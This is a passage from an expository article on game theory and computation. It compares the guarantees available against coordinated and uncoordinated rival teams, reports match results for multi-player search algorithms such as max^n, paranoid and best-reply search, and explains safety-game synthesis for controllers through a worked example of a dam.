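The guaranteed value is 1/2 in every row. With ten rivals, the merged model still gives the correct guarantee but poorly estimates what rivals without a signal can do.

Basilico and colleagues prove the limit by turning the coordinated plan into a separate strategy for each team member. One member plays each action with the same probability as in the plan. Every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions it used in the plan. Suppose the team has two members, and the plan includes some pair of actions with probability x. The first member plays its part with probability at least x. The second chooses among at most m actions, so it plays its part with probability at least 1/m, and the pair comes up with probability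 at least x/m. Because no payoff is negative, the team earns at least 1/m of what the plan would have earned.

Schulman and Vazirani show that simply dropping the signal while every member keeps its odds from the plan can't give any such limit. Suppose a plan has two rivals take a rare action together once in 100 rounds. If each takes it separately with probability 1/100, they do so together only once in 10,000 rounds. Schulman and Vazirani's method makes rare actions more common. Each rival would take this action about 7 per cent of the time, so both would take it about once in 200 rounds, half as often as planned.

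They also study contests between two teams that both lack a signal, with payoffs from −1 to 1. The order in which the teams commit to the probabilities of their actions can matter a great deal, even if nobody sees the actions. If each team has k members with two actions each, committing last rather than first can be worth up to 2(1 − 2^(1−k)). This maximum is 0 with one player on each side and 1 for teams of two, which is half the distance between the worst and best payoffs. It approaches the whole distance as the teams grow.

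These figures are worst cases, and Basilico and colleagues also prove that in some games a team loses nothing by lacking a signal. The loss depends on whether the rivals must act together to do harm and whether the player could escape by knowing their plan. A company is in the position of the player with the coin if it must choose between two regional markets and its two large rivals can drive it out only by both entering the market it chooses.

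If the player got 0 whenever at least one rival matched, the rivals could agree that one will always show heads and the other tails. The player would get 0 even knowing of the agreement, so a signal would not help the rivals and merging them into one would be harmless.

### What a computer can find

Linear programming can find the best guarantee against a merged rival. In the three-coin game, the program maximizes v subject to v ≤ 1 − r (the rivals choose two heads), v ≤ r (two tails) and v ≤ 1 (one of each). The solution is r = v = 1/2. Larger games need one constraint for every combination of rival moves. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rivals, but the method is efficient when the number of rivals is fixed.

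The punishment value is harder to compute when the rivals act independently, because it depends on products of their probabilities. In one of Hansen and colleagues' examples, two rivals each choose to attack or wait. The player bets that both will attack, that the first will wait, or that the second will wait, and gets 1 if the bet is right. If the rivals can coordinate, they choose with equal probability among the three plans in which at least one attacks, which holds the player to an expected payoff of 1/3. If they can't, their best strategy is for each to attack with probability (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and the player's expected payoff is about 0.382. This value is irrational even though every payoff in the game is 0 or 1, so it can't be the optimal value of a linear program with whole-number inputs, which would be a fraction.

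The problem is worse in larger games, as Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007) showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*. The folk theorem implies that players who repeat a game indefinitely can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than their punishment value, because the others can threaten to punish anyone who deviates. To carry out this threat, the others need to know how to punish, which is easy to compute with two players. With three players who have n actions each, Borgs and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find the punishment value to within 3/n², even if all payoffs are 0 or 1. An efficient method for doing so would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution.

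The proof uses the problem of coloring a network of n points with three colors so that no two linked points have the same color. Each rival names a point and a color, and the player tries to guess the point that one of them has named. The player gets 1 for a correct guess or if the rivals contradict each other by giving the same point different colors or linked points the same color. If the network has a valid coloring, each rival can name a random point and its color in that coloring, which holds the player's expected payoff to 1/n. If it has none, the rivals will sometimes contradict each other, and the player can expect at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Computing the punishment value precisely enough would therefore determine whether a valid coloring exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

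Coordination removes this difficulty. Rivals with a shared signal could pick one point at random and both call it red. They would never contradict each other, and the player would get 1/n on any network. More generally, Farina says that as team members communicate more, the team earns more and its best strategy becomes easier to compute.

Borgs and colleagues add that the rivals would struggle to compute the odds that achieve the punishment value. In a large game, rivals without a signal may therefore fail to hold the player even to that value, so it can be too pessimistic a forecast of the player's payoff. The difficulty depends partly on the precision required. Hansen and colleagues proved that approximating the value is NP-hard even when the permitted error shrinks much more slowly than 3/n² as the game grows. For a fixed error, such as 0.01, they give a method whose running time grows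 faster than any power of n but much more slowly than an exponential.

Predicting the rivals' behavior can remain hard even if an analyst accepts any Nash equilibrium rather than the one that is best for the team. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) show in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that if both sides have at least two members who act independently, finding even an approximate equilibrium is as hard as in games with no zero-sum structure. They think this explains why some natural learning algorithms never converge in games of two against two.

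### What a merged player assumes about its members

Merging several rivals into one player assumes that they all want the advised player to do badly. If one of them is a supplier that profits when the player does, the three-coin game has a different result. The supplier can announce that it will always show tails, and the player can show heads and get 1. Even rivals who share an opponent may want different things. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) handles such teams by requiring that the shared signal never recommend an action that a member would rather not take. A merged player has no such limit, because it can sacrifice the interests of any member.

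It also has a signal that the advised player can't see. Farina compares this to a team that writes several joint plans, puts them in envelopes and secretly picks one before the game. The members can pick the same envelope without talking by seeding identical random number generators from a common clock. The advised player can read the clock too, so the scheme works only while the rule that turns the time into a plan stays secret. A player who learned the rule would get 1 every time in the three-coin game.

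Merging the rivals usually assumes that they pool what they know. Suppose the first rival has a spy who sees the advised player's coin. If the first rival can tell the second in time, they can always match the coin, and the player gets 0. If not, the second rival has to guess, and a player who tosses a fair coin is sure of an average of 1/2. A model that gives the spy's report to a single merged rival puts the guaranteed value at 0 in both cases, which in the second case is a valid lower bound but lower than necessary. Merging gives exact guarantees in the original game because nobody learns anything before choosing. When the rivals have private information, it stays exact only if each part of the merged player acts only on what that rival would know.

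*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such a team as one player with a faulty memory. In bridge, for example, this player would see one partner's cards, choose a card, and forget the hand before choosing for the other partner. Finding the player's best coordinated strategy is NP-hard. Carminati and colleagues convert the game into an equivalent one in which the player forgets nothing, so that standard methods can solve it. The conversion works well when the team members know nearly the same things. The new game is at most (b + 1)^(k+1) times the size of the original, where b is the largest number of actions available at any turn and k measures how much the members' information differs. When b is 3, each increase of 1 in k multiplies this limit by four.

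## Board games with three or more players

Opponents in a turn-based board game with perfect information don't need the secret signal that the rivals in the three-coin game used to coordinate their random choices. Backward induction finds a fixed best move for every position, so each opponent can play their part just by looking at the board. If the opponents all want to hurt one player as much as possible, they can do everything a single environment player could do. The single-adversary model's doubtful assumption is that they want this, because each of them is usually trying to win.

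Programmers can test this assumption about opponents by having programs that make different assumptions play each other thousands of times. The matches measure how useful an assumption is rather than how accurate it is, because a program with a false model of its opponents can still win if that model lets it search further ahead.

### Three ways to look ahead

Luckhardt and Irani proposed the oldest method, max^n, in 1986. The program gives each position at the end of its search a list of scores, one for each player. It then uses backward induction, with each player choosing the move that gives them the highest score. If the search reaches the end of the game, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

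Paranoid search assumes that all the opponents are allied against the program, which reduces the game to a two-player one that minimax can solve. *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games* (Sturtevant and Korf, 2000) described this reduction. *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* (Schadd and Winands) later proposed a compromise in which only the opponent who can do the most damage moves between two of the program's turns, and the others pass.

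A small tree from Schadd and Winands shows how the first two methods differ. Player 1 moves left or right, and then player 2 does the same. The search stops there, with these scores:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Scores of players 1, 2 and 3 | Player 1's score minus the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 6, 2, 6 | −2 |
| Left | Right | 4, 1, 6 | −3 |
| Right | Left | 7, 2, 9 | −4 |
| Right | Right | 5, 2, 1 | 2 |

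Under max^n, if player 1 goes left, player 2 also goes left, because 2 is better than 1, and player 1 gets 6. If player 1 goes right, player 2 gets 2 either way. A program that breaks ties by taking the first move on its list values Right at 7 and goes right. One that breaks ties against player 1 values Right at only 5 and goes left. The recommended move depends on the tie-breaking rule, and knowing player 2's scores doesn't help, because player 2 has no preference between the two replies to Right.

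The paranoid program of Schadd and Winands uses the last column and assumes that both opponents try to minimize that number. Left is then worth −3 and Right −4, so the program goes left, unlike max^n with the first tie-breaking rule. But paranoid search also depends on a convention about what the opponents are trying to reduce. If they care only about lowering player 1's own score, Left is worth 4 and Right 5, so the program goes right.

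*Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Sturtevant and Bowling, 2006) points out that paranoid search can guarantee a lower bound on a player's score, while max^n can't, because the opponents may be playing a different equilibrium from the one it found.

Schadd and Winands use another tree to illustrate best-reply search. After the program's first option, player 2's possible replies would leave the program with 3 or 9, and player 3's would leave it with 5 or 2. The option is worth 2 because player 3 has the most damaging reply. After the second option, player 2's first reply leaves the program with 1, so the program can reject that option without examining the remaining replies.

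Best-reply search lets only one opponent respond to each of the program's moves, much as the telecom planner allowed only one outsider to react to a discount. It therefore misses attacks that take two opponents, and the program may do worse than the search predicts. The search also assumes that the other opponents pass, which most games don't allow, so it spends time on positions that could never arise. It may also overlook an opponent's forced moves that would help the program.

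### The case for assuming the worst

The main argument for paranoid search is that it allows alpha-beta pruning, which saves work. In the tree above, a paranoid program could skip the last reply to Right. A max^n program can't, because it models player 2 as choosing by player 2's own score. Player 2 might never make a reply that is terrible for player 1, so the program has to look at the other replies. Max^n allows some pruning if the scores have known limits, but much less than paranoid search does.

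Suppose each position has b possible moves and the program looks d turns ahead in a game with n players. Without pruning, max^n examines b^d positions. Paranoid search examines about b^(d(n−1)/n) in the best case, when it always tries the strongest moves first. With ten moves per position, three players and six turns, max^n examines a million positions and paranoid search about 10,000. Best-reply search examines about 500 to cover the same six turns, because it replaces each pair of opponents' turns with a single turn.

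In a game with n players, a paranoid program can search up to n/(n−1) times as deep as a max^n program that examines the same number of positions: 1.5 times as deep with three players, but only 1.2 times with six. As the number of opponents grows, this benefit shrinks, and the assumption that they all conspire against the program usually becomes less plausible.

The saving also depends on the game. Sturtevant and Korf measured it on 200 game trees, each 15 moves deep, from the three-player card game Sergeant Major. Their best pruning method for max^n reduced the number of positions by a factor of roughly 1,900. With the paranoid reduction, the factor was three times as large, and adding estimated limits on the scores multiplied it by another 12.

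### Matches between the three methods

Schadd and Winands compared the methods in three games. Chinese Checkers is a race across a star-shaped board, Focus involves stacking and capturing pieces, and Rolit is a version of Othello for up to four players. The programs had 250 milliseconds, one second or five seconds per move. Going first or having two copies of the same program in a game can be an advantage, so they used every seating that included both programs equally often. Three-player games have six such seatings. Most comparisons used about 1,000 games, giving a margin of error of about three percentage points.

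They first repeated an experiment by Sturtevant in which paranoid search had beaten max^n in 60.6% of three-player Chinese Checkers games. In their 600 games at 250 milliseconds per move, paranoid search won 58.3%. When they added standard search enhancements, it won 79.0%. Both programs now stored positions they had already examined, but only the paranoid program also used two techniques for trying strong moves first, which make alpha-beta pruning more effective. The larger margin therefore comes partly from the enhancements that a paranoid search tree allows, and is weak evidence of whether the opponents were really conspiring.

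Results from the two-player version of the game support this reading. With only one opponent, no coalition can form, yet the paranoid program won 95.5% of games against max^n without the enhancements. Schadd and Winands attribute this to the paranoid program searching further ahead.

Best-reply search did better still, beating max^n in 72% to 88% of Chinese Checkers games, 81% to 95% of Focus games and 64% to 69% of Rolit games, depending on the number of players and the time per move. Against paranoid search, it won 71% to 76% of Chinese Checkers games with three players, but 57% to 61% with four or six. It also won 58% to 68% of Focus games against paranoid search. Its results against paranoid search in three-player Rolit were erratic: it won 29% of games with 250 milliseconds per move, 58% with one second and 49.5% with five seconds.

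A program that is good at exploiting one type of opponent may struggle against two types at once, so Schadd and Winands also put one program of each kind at the same table. With one second per move, they won these shares of about 1,000 games:

| Three-player game | Best-reply | Paranoid | Max^n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers | 59.9% | 32.3% | 7.8% |
| Focus | 61.8% | 31.9% | 6.3% |
| Rolit | 39.8% | 41.7% | 18.5% |

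Nijssen and Winands, in *An Overview of Search Techniques in Multi-Player Games*, ran a similar tournament and added Blokus, a four-player game of fitting pieces onto a board. Best-reply search also won most often in Blokus, taking 49% to 67% of the games. In Rolit, best-reply search won 61% of three-player games at one second per move, but paranoid search won 67% at five seconds. Cohen-Solal (2026), in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games*, calls Rolit so chaotic that planning is impossible in practice, which may explain why nobody has found a stable ranking of search methods for it.

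In six-player Chinese Checkers at five seconds per move, max^n won 24% of the games in Nijssen and Winands' tournament, while paranoid search won 11%. Nijssen and Winands think paranoid search did worse because it can prune very little with so many players.

### More depth, more pessimism

A conspiracy becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, so a paranoid program tends to rate its position lower as it looks further ahead. Three-player Rolit on a six-by-six board is an extreme case. Schadd and Winands report that if their opponents conspire, the first two players can't be sure of any points, and the third can be sure of only one, for the last piece placed. If a program playing first could search to the end, it would find that every opening move guarantees 0. This value is correct but doesn't help the program choose a move, so it could play badly, even though a shallower search would have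 found differences between the moves.

It is less clear how much this matters in real matches. Standard Rolit has 60 moves, and the paranoid programs searched no more than about nine turns ahead. In Schadd and Winands's three-way tournament, the paranoid program won 43% of Focus games at 250 milliseconds but only 27% at five seconds, as one would expect if it had become too cautious. But its win rate in Rolit rose from 39% to 45%. The other programs also had more time, so the paranoid program may have won fewer Focus games only because they made better use of the extra time.

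*Opponent-Pruning Paranoid Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020) avoided this problem by fixing the search depth. It used BRS+, a variant of best-reply search in which the other opponents play the move that a simple rule ranks first instead of passing. In four-player Chinese Checkers, looking three turns ahead won 51.6% of games against looking two ahead, and looking four ahead won only 48.0% against three. Looking five ahead then won 89.3% against four. The fifth turn is the program's own next move, so this is the first depth at which it can plan two of its moves together. The five-turn search also won 59.9% of games against a six-turn search. The sixth turn belongs to an opponent, and the program assumes that this move will be hostile but doesn't search far enough to see its own reply.

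Baier and Kaisers also tried letting opponents choose from a limited number of highly ranked moves, with the limits tuned to the game and the time available. At 250 milliseconds per move, this program beat max^n in 95% of three-player games, 88% of four-player games and 71% of six-player games. They suggest that max^n does better with more players because a conspiracy of everyone else becomes less realistic. This explanation is compatible with Nijssen and Winands's pruning explanation, and the two effects are hard to separate using matches between programs that prune.

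### Switching assumptions during a game

Opponents may be more or less hostile depending on the score. In a game with a single winner, finishing second is worth no more than finishing last, so players who are behind have a reason to attack the leader. *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games*, by Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, presents a method called MP-Mix that takes this into account. Before each move, the program estimates every player's position and measures the gap between the best and second best. If the program leads by at least a set margin, it uses paranoid search. If someone else leads by at least a set margin, it chooses the move that leaves the leader worst off, assuming the other players will pursue their own scores. Otherwise it uses max^n.

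MP-Mix was tested in Hearts, a card game in which players try to avoid penalty points. The programs couldn't see the other hands, so they dealt many random ones and chose the card that came out best most often. Each program played 500 tournaments against three max^n programs, so one as good as max^n would have won about 25%. MP-Mix won 32%, and a version that could defend a lead but never attack a leader won 28%. Max^n won 23% and paranoid search slightly more than 20%.

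A version that attacked leaders but never switched to defense came last, with 16%. An attack on the leader helps everyone who is behind, but only the attacker bears the loss. The three max^n programs never attacked, so they improved their relative positions while the attacker weakened itself. Opponents may all want someone to stop the leader without forming the coalition that paranoid search assumes.

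The gains were larger in Risk, a war game in which players conquer territories on a world map. In six-player games with two programs of each type, MP-Mix won 43% of 750 games at its best setting, compared with 30% for paranoid search and 27% for max^n. The 43% somewhat overstates the method's strength because the best setting was chosen after the results were known. In another 750 games with fixed settings, MP-Mix played against one max^n program, one paranoid program and three programs built on expert rules. It won 27%, and the runner-up won 20%.

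Zuckerman and colleagues explain the difference with a measure they call opponent impact, the share of positions in which a player can make some opponent worse off. It is zero in bingo, where nobody can affect anyone else's card. They sampled positions and estimated it at about 35% for Hearts and 85% for Risk. The explanation is plausible, because assuming that opponents are hostile matters only if they can do harm, but two games are not enough to establish it.

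### Opponents whose aims are unknown

MP-Mix adjusts to the score, but it still assumes that the opponents' goals are known. Sturtevant and Bowling tested what happens when they aren't. They used three-player Spades with all cards face up, which made it a perfect-information game. Before each hand, players bid on how many rounds, called tricks, they will win. They lose points if they fall short of their bid and, in the long run, if they win too many extra tricks. Some programs played to win as many tricks as possible, while others played to avoid extra ones.

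Avoiding extra tricks is generally the better strategy. A program that did so won 59.0% of games against trick-maximizers when it correctly assumed that they were maximizing tricks, but only 44.0% when it wrongly assumed that they shared its aim. In both cases the trick-maximizers modeled the program's aim incorrectly. When they modeled it correctly, the program's mistake reduced its win rate even more, from 74.7% to 53.5%.

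Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy is soft-max^n, which keeps several possible outcomes for a position instead of one. It rules out a move only if every outcome is worse for the player making it than every outcome of some other move. In the small tree above, player 2 still answers Left with Left, so Left is worth 6. After Right, soft-max^n keeps both tied outcomes, so Right is worth 7 or 5. Max^n would use a tie-breaking rule to keep only one of them, and so could miss the risk of getting 5.

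A program can also use soft-max^n when it is less sure what its opponents want. If player 2 might not care about the difference between 1 and 2, Left could lead to 6 or 4, and Right could lead to 7 or 5. Right then has both the better average and the better worst case. In the Spades experiment, Sturtevant and Bowling also tested a program that assumed only that opponents preferred making their bid to missing it. It won 53.5% of games in the setting where a program had won 59.0% with a correct assumption and 44.0% with a wrong one. In the other setting it won 68.5%. Both results were closer to those for a correct assumption than to those for a wrong one.

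The program can narrow down its opponents' aims from their play. If an opponent avoids an extra trick that it could certainly have won, it isn't trying to maximize tricks. In 900 test hands with three possible types of opponent, the program could rule out a type in about one hand in six. Games averaged 15 hands, so this was often enough to affect the result. Sturtevant and Bowling warn that the method could fail against people, because a person may not fit any of the types and the program might rule them all out.

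### Monte Carlo and learned programs

If paranoid search wins because of pruning, it should lose its advantage in a program that doesn't prune. Nijssen and Winands tested this with Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't use alpha-beta pruning. They built three versions that were alike except for what they assumed about opponents in the search tree. With five seconds per move, these versions won the following shares of about 1,000 games:

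| Game | Max^n tree | Paranoid tree | Best-reply tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Checkers, 3 players | 54.2% | 19.0% | 26.8% |
| Chinese Checkers, 6 players | 63.6% | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| Focus, 4 players | 41.6% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Rolit, 3 players | 67.3% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Blokus, 4 players | 33.0% | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Max^n had been the weakest method in almost every earlier match, but here it was the strongest in every game except Blokus, where the three methods were about equal. All three versions played out similar numbers of games, so differences in speed can't explain the result. This is the best evidence that treating the opponents as one enemy described them poorly in most of these games, and that the savings in computing had made up for this in the earlier matches.

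Nijssen and Winands then matched the max^n version of Monte Carlo search against ordinary best-reply search. Best-reply search won at least 58% of the games in every Focus match, while Monte Carlo search won at least 78% in every Rolit match. In three-player Chinese Checkers, Monte Carlo search won 22% of games at 250 milliseconds per move and 60% at five seconds. With six players and five seconds per move, it won 90%.

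More recent programs learn to judge positions by playing against themselves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for two-player games such as chess and Go, combines this learning with Monte Carlo tree search. *Multiplayer AlphaZero* (Petosa and Balch, 2019) adapts it to two simple three-player games, in which Petosa and Balch found that it consistently beat plain Monte Carlo search. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 5 × 5 Multiplayer Go* (Driss, Arjonilla and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to three-player Go on a small board, using a network that predicts a separate score for each player, as in max^n. When three plain Monte Carlo programs played each other, the first, second and third to play averaged 11.5, 7.1 and 6.3 points. An AlphaZero program that replaced one of them averaged about 16 points playing first, 10 playing second and 11 playing third.

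Driss and colleagues had their programs maximize points rather than wins. A player who can no longer win may still be able to decide who does, but a program that maximizes only wins rates those choices equally. This is the same tie-breaking problem as in max^n, and counting points makes such ties less common.

Neither study included a learned program that used paranoid search. Cohen-Solal compared the assumptions directly in eight games for three or more players, giving the main search methods the same learned evaluations. Each program had ten seconds per move and played 2,700 or 3,600 matches per game against opponents that all used max^n. A win scored 100, a draw 0 and a loss −100. An average program has a negative score because it faces two or three opponents and usually only one player can win.

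Cohen-Solal's own method, Safe Unbounded Max^n, performed best overall. It makes the same assumption about opponents as max^n, but it keeps extending the line that looks best instead of searching every line to the same depth. It then plays the move it explored most often. The table gives its average score over all eight games and its scores in Blokus and in Quadrothello, a four-player version of Othello that Cohen-Solal designed to be less chaotic than Rolit.

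| Method | Eight games | Blokus | Quadrothello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Unbounded Max^n | −16 | −45 | −12 |
| Max^n | −33 | −47 | −48 |
| BRS+ | −33 | −42 | −81 |
| Paranoid | −33 | −37 | −81 |

Selective search let max^n reach much of the depth that had once required pruning. The ordinary versions of max^n and paranoid search performed equally well on average, but with only one second per move, max^n scored −33 and paranoid search −38. Cohen-Solal attributes this to pruning saving less in a short search, so that it makes up for less of the harm done by paranoid search's false assumption. The comparison may also favor max^n slightly, because the evaluations came from programs that used the max^n assumption in self-play.

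Monte Carlo search did badly in this study, averaging −71 without the learned evaluations and −50 with them. Plain Monte Carlo search was the best method in only two games, three-player Hex and a four-player version of Amazons, where Cohen-Solal infers that the learned evaluations were poor.

Results varied widely between games, which the averages do not show. Paranoid search was the best method in Blokus, but in Quadrothello it scored −81, which means it won only about one match in ten. Each Quadrothello player can place pieces in only one half of the board, so one of the three opponents can never place a piece in the program's half. Cohen-Solal plans to study whether the amount of interaction between players explains such differences. He expects a paranoid version of his selective search to be the strongest program for Blokus, but he has not yet tested it.

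## Software that must work whatever its surroundings do

Paranoid search often won board games even though it modeled the opponents inaccurately. Engineers who design control software have a better reason to treat the environment as a hostile opponent. The controller of a hydroelectric dam must prevent floods in any weather, and its designers want proof that it always will.

Reactive synthesis can supply such a proof. Designers specify what the program must achieve, and a computer works out a program that achieves it. The program is "reactive" because it keeps responding to inputs for as long as it runs. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) traces the problem back to the logician Alonzo Church and its modern form to Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner. Pnueli and Rosner wrote specifications in linear temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually" and so can express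 requirements such as "every request for power is eventually met". The computer treats the task as a game in which the environment player chooses all the inputs and the controller chooses the outputs. A winning strategy for the controller is the program.

### A dam with six positions

Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, explains the method with a dam that must manage its water level and supply power. A smaller version of that game has six positions:

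| Position | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Environment | Medium (nothing happens), Rising (rain), Request (the grid asks for power) |
| Rising | Controller | Medium (let water out), High (hold it back) |
| Request | Controller | Low (let water out), Failure (hold it back) |
| Low | Environment | Low (no rain), Medium (rain) |
| High | Environment | High (no rain), Failure (rain) |
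| Failure | Nobody | Failure |

Failure means either a flood or an unmet request for power. This is a safety game, in which the controller wins if Failure never happens. The same game is a reachability game for the environment player, which wins by reaching a target, in this case Failure, at least once.

An algorithm can solve the game by marking every position from which the environment player can force a failure. It starts by marking Failure. In each round, it then marks any environment position with at least one move to a marked position, and any controller position whose moves all lead to marked positions. It stops when a round marks no new positions.

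In the first round, High gets a mark because rain there causes a flood. Request doesn't, because the controller can avoid Failure by letting water out. In the second round, Rising stays unmarked because it has a move to Medium as well as one to High. Medium and Low have no moves to a marked position, so the procedure stops. The resulting program lets water out at Rising and Request. If the dam starts at Medium, the program keeps it away from High and Failure forever.

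The mark on High means only that no program can guarantee the dam's safety from there. The dam may still not flood because, as Brice says of the same position in the larger game, a drought might protect it for a while.

### Why a hostile environment suits this problem

Unlike the telecom provider, the designer of a digital controller can often be sure that the model includes every move the outside world can make. For example, a program with three on-off inputs can receive only eight combinations at each step, so the game can include them all. The proof then covers every sequence of inputs, whether it comes from a saboteur, a storm or a faulty sensor. Brice contrasts this with machine learning, which relies on incomplete data and so can offer only statistical assurance.

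Savage's complaint about pessimism is weaker here, because he accepted worst-case reasoning for severe losses, and a flood is one. A designer can also treat the guarantee as a minimum requirement and choose the best program that meets it, for example the one that wastes the least water.

The proof still depends on the model of the dam being accurate. The table assumes that rain can raise the water by only one level before the controller acts. If a cloudburst could raise the water straight from Medium to High, Medium would get a mark in the second round, and the marks would eventually spread to all six positions.

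### What turns and full visibility save

Once the marking procedure ends, the environment player can win from any marked position by always moving to one marked in an earlier round, and the controller can win from any unmarked position by never moving to a marked one. *Games on Graphs* (2024) uses this argument to prove that all reachability games on finite graphs are determined, meaning that one player or the other has a winning strategy from every position. This helps designers because, when no program can win, the environment player has a winning strategy that shows how any program would fail.

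The procedure is also fast, with a running time proportional to the number of positions and moves. The winning strategy depends only on the current position, so the program can be a lookup table. Fijalkow (2026), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on these games, calls this linear-time method "the most fundamental result in the book".

However, the game may be enormous. If the designer starts from a formula in temporal logic instead of a list of positions, the work can grow doubly exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is more than four billion when n is 5. A real dam's water level also varies continuously instead of taking one of three values, so the game has infinitely many positions, and there may be no algorithm that solves it. Heim and Dimitrova (2026) point out in *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* that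 the marking may then never stop, and they develop shortcuts that cover infinitely many rounds in one step.

If both sides move at once, a player may need to randomize, as in matching pennies. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a player who throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other player chooses a window to stand behind, and they play again after each miss. A thrower who picks the window by coin toss has an even chance of a hit in each round and will eventually hit with probability 1, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees a hit. The chance of missing ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

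In another of their games, a player hides behind a hill and wants to run home past an opponent who has one snowball. If he runs with probability p in each round, he gets home without being hit with probability at least 1 − p. With p at 0.01, his chance is at least 99%, though he waits 100 rounds on average if the opponent never throws. He can do better by making p smaller, but if p is zero he never gets home, so there is no best strategy. de Alfaro and colleagues can still work out quickly whether a player can win with probability 1 or come arbitrarily close to it, although the time grows with the square of the game's size instead of in proportion to it. For a dam, the greater drawback is having a probability of success instead of a certainty. According to *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Safety Games* (2008), the best strategy in safety games with simultaneous moves may require irrational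 probabilities.

Hidden information can greatly increase the computation needed to solve a game. A controller that can't see its exact position has to track the set of positions it might be in. Six positions form 63 possible sets, and 30 positions form more than a billion. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) explain in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* that solving reachability games takes polynomial time with full visibility but exponential time in the worst case without it. Determinacy also fails, meaning that in some games neither side has a strategy that is certain to win. In their example of such a game, a player must choose between two moves without seeing which of two positions the opponent has picked. The player can still win with probability 1 by tossing a coin each time.

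Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi had argued that partial observation makes synthesis no harder, because synthesis from a temporal-logic formula is in the same complexity class with or without it. Chatterjee and colleagues reply that this is true only because the formula is so compact, which makes the problem so hard already that hidden information doesn't move it into a higher class. The effect of hidden information also depends on the game. A dam controller that couldn't tell Rising from Request would do just as well, because letting water out is right in both cases.

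Observation delays cause a similar problem because the controller must act on a past state of the game. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) studies shields, programs that override an AI system's unsafe actions. Designers can compute a shield by solving a safety game, and Cano Córdoba extends this method to delayed observations and tests it in a driving simulator.

### When no program can win

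The dam's specification was achievable only because the grid never asked for power when the water was low. Suppose that it can, and that the dam then has none to give. This adds a single move, from Low to Failure, and the marking now goes as follows:

| Round | New marks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Failure | |
| 1 | High, Low | Rain at High or a request at Low causes a failure |
| 2 | Request | Letting water out leads to Low, and holding it back is a failure |
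| 3 | Medium | The grid can ask for power |
| 4 | Rising | Medium and High both have marks |

The environment player can now force a failure from every state. The specification is still sensible, and a real dam might meet it for years, but a standard synthesis program would report it as unrealizable and produce nothing. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that has to keep visiting every room in an apartment. A hostile environment player can open each door while the robot is far away and close it as the robot approaches. The robot can't win, but no real apartment behaves like this.

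Even then, some programs are better than others. At Request, supplying power may lead to a failure later, but refusing is an immediate failure. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) discusses methods that rule out a strategy if another succeeds in every case where the first does and in at least one more. It also describes controllers that warn a human operator when a failure is near.

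### Assumptions that the program can break

The usual remedy is to state an assumption about the environment and require the program to succeed only when the assumption holds. Bloem and colleagues report an automated method that helps find one by removing as few of the environment player's moves as possible. In the dam game, removing one move is enough, and the designer can assume either that the grid never requests power at Low or that it never requests power at Medium. The second assumption also makes the specification achievable from Medium, but only by supposing that there will be no demand for the dam's electricity.

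A well-known defect of this remedy is that a program can satisfy the specification by making the environment break the assumption. The specification now has the form "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", which is also true whenever the assumption is false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win unless one of the team's players gets hurt, and then injures a player in the last few minutes.

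Their technical example is a program that must grant every request at the next step. The designer assumes that requests never stop coming and that none is repeated before the program has granted it. If the program grants nothing, the environment must either stop sending requests or repeat one. Either breaks the assumption, so the program meets its specification without granting any requests. The vacuum robot can do much the same by parking in front of a door to keep it from opening.

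Making the environment violate the program's assumptions might be acceptable if the environment were an enemy, but it is often the rest of the same system, built by other teams. Even a program that never causes a violation may take advantage of one. Bloem and colleagues imagine an air traffic system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification allows the system to serve none of them.

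One way to reduce the problem is to make the program lose if it breaks a safety guarantee before the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the trick in the request example, unless the program only has to grant requests eventually, because then it never breaks its guarantee at any one moment. Another way is to use only assumptions that the environment can fulfil whatever the program does. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) supports this, though Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong. The assumption about requests doesn't qualify, because the environment can't fulfil it unless the program grants something.

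Krishna and colleagues drop the assumption that the environment is hostile. They assume that the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening, as long as it doesn't block any, and that there is an upper limit on the time between openings of these doors. A computer prepares one strategy in advance for each possible set of working doors, or 1,024 strategies for ten doors. The robot then watches the doors and increasingly uses the strategy that fits what it has seen. Krishna and colleagues prove that it ends up with the best strategy with probability 1, and in their tests this took a few hundred steps. The proof does not cover doors that respond to the robot's position, a case the hostile model was designed to handle.

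### Giving each outsider a goal

Many agents in a system's environment have goals that a designer could write down. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (2026) calls treating the environment as a single block "often too crude". *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (2024) argues that, in practice, it is often easier to state the goals of a human operator or an autonomous robot than to model everything they might do.

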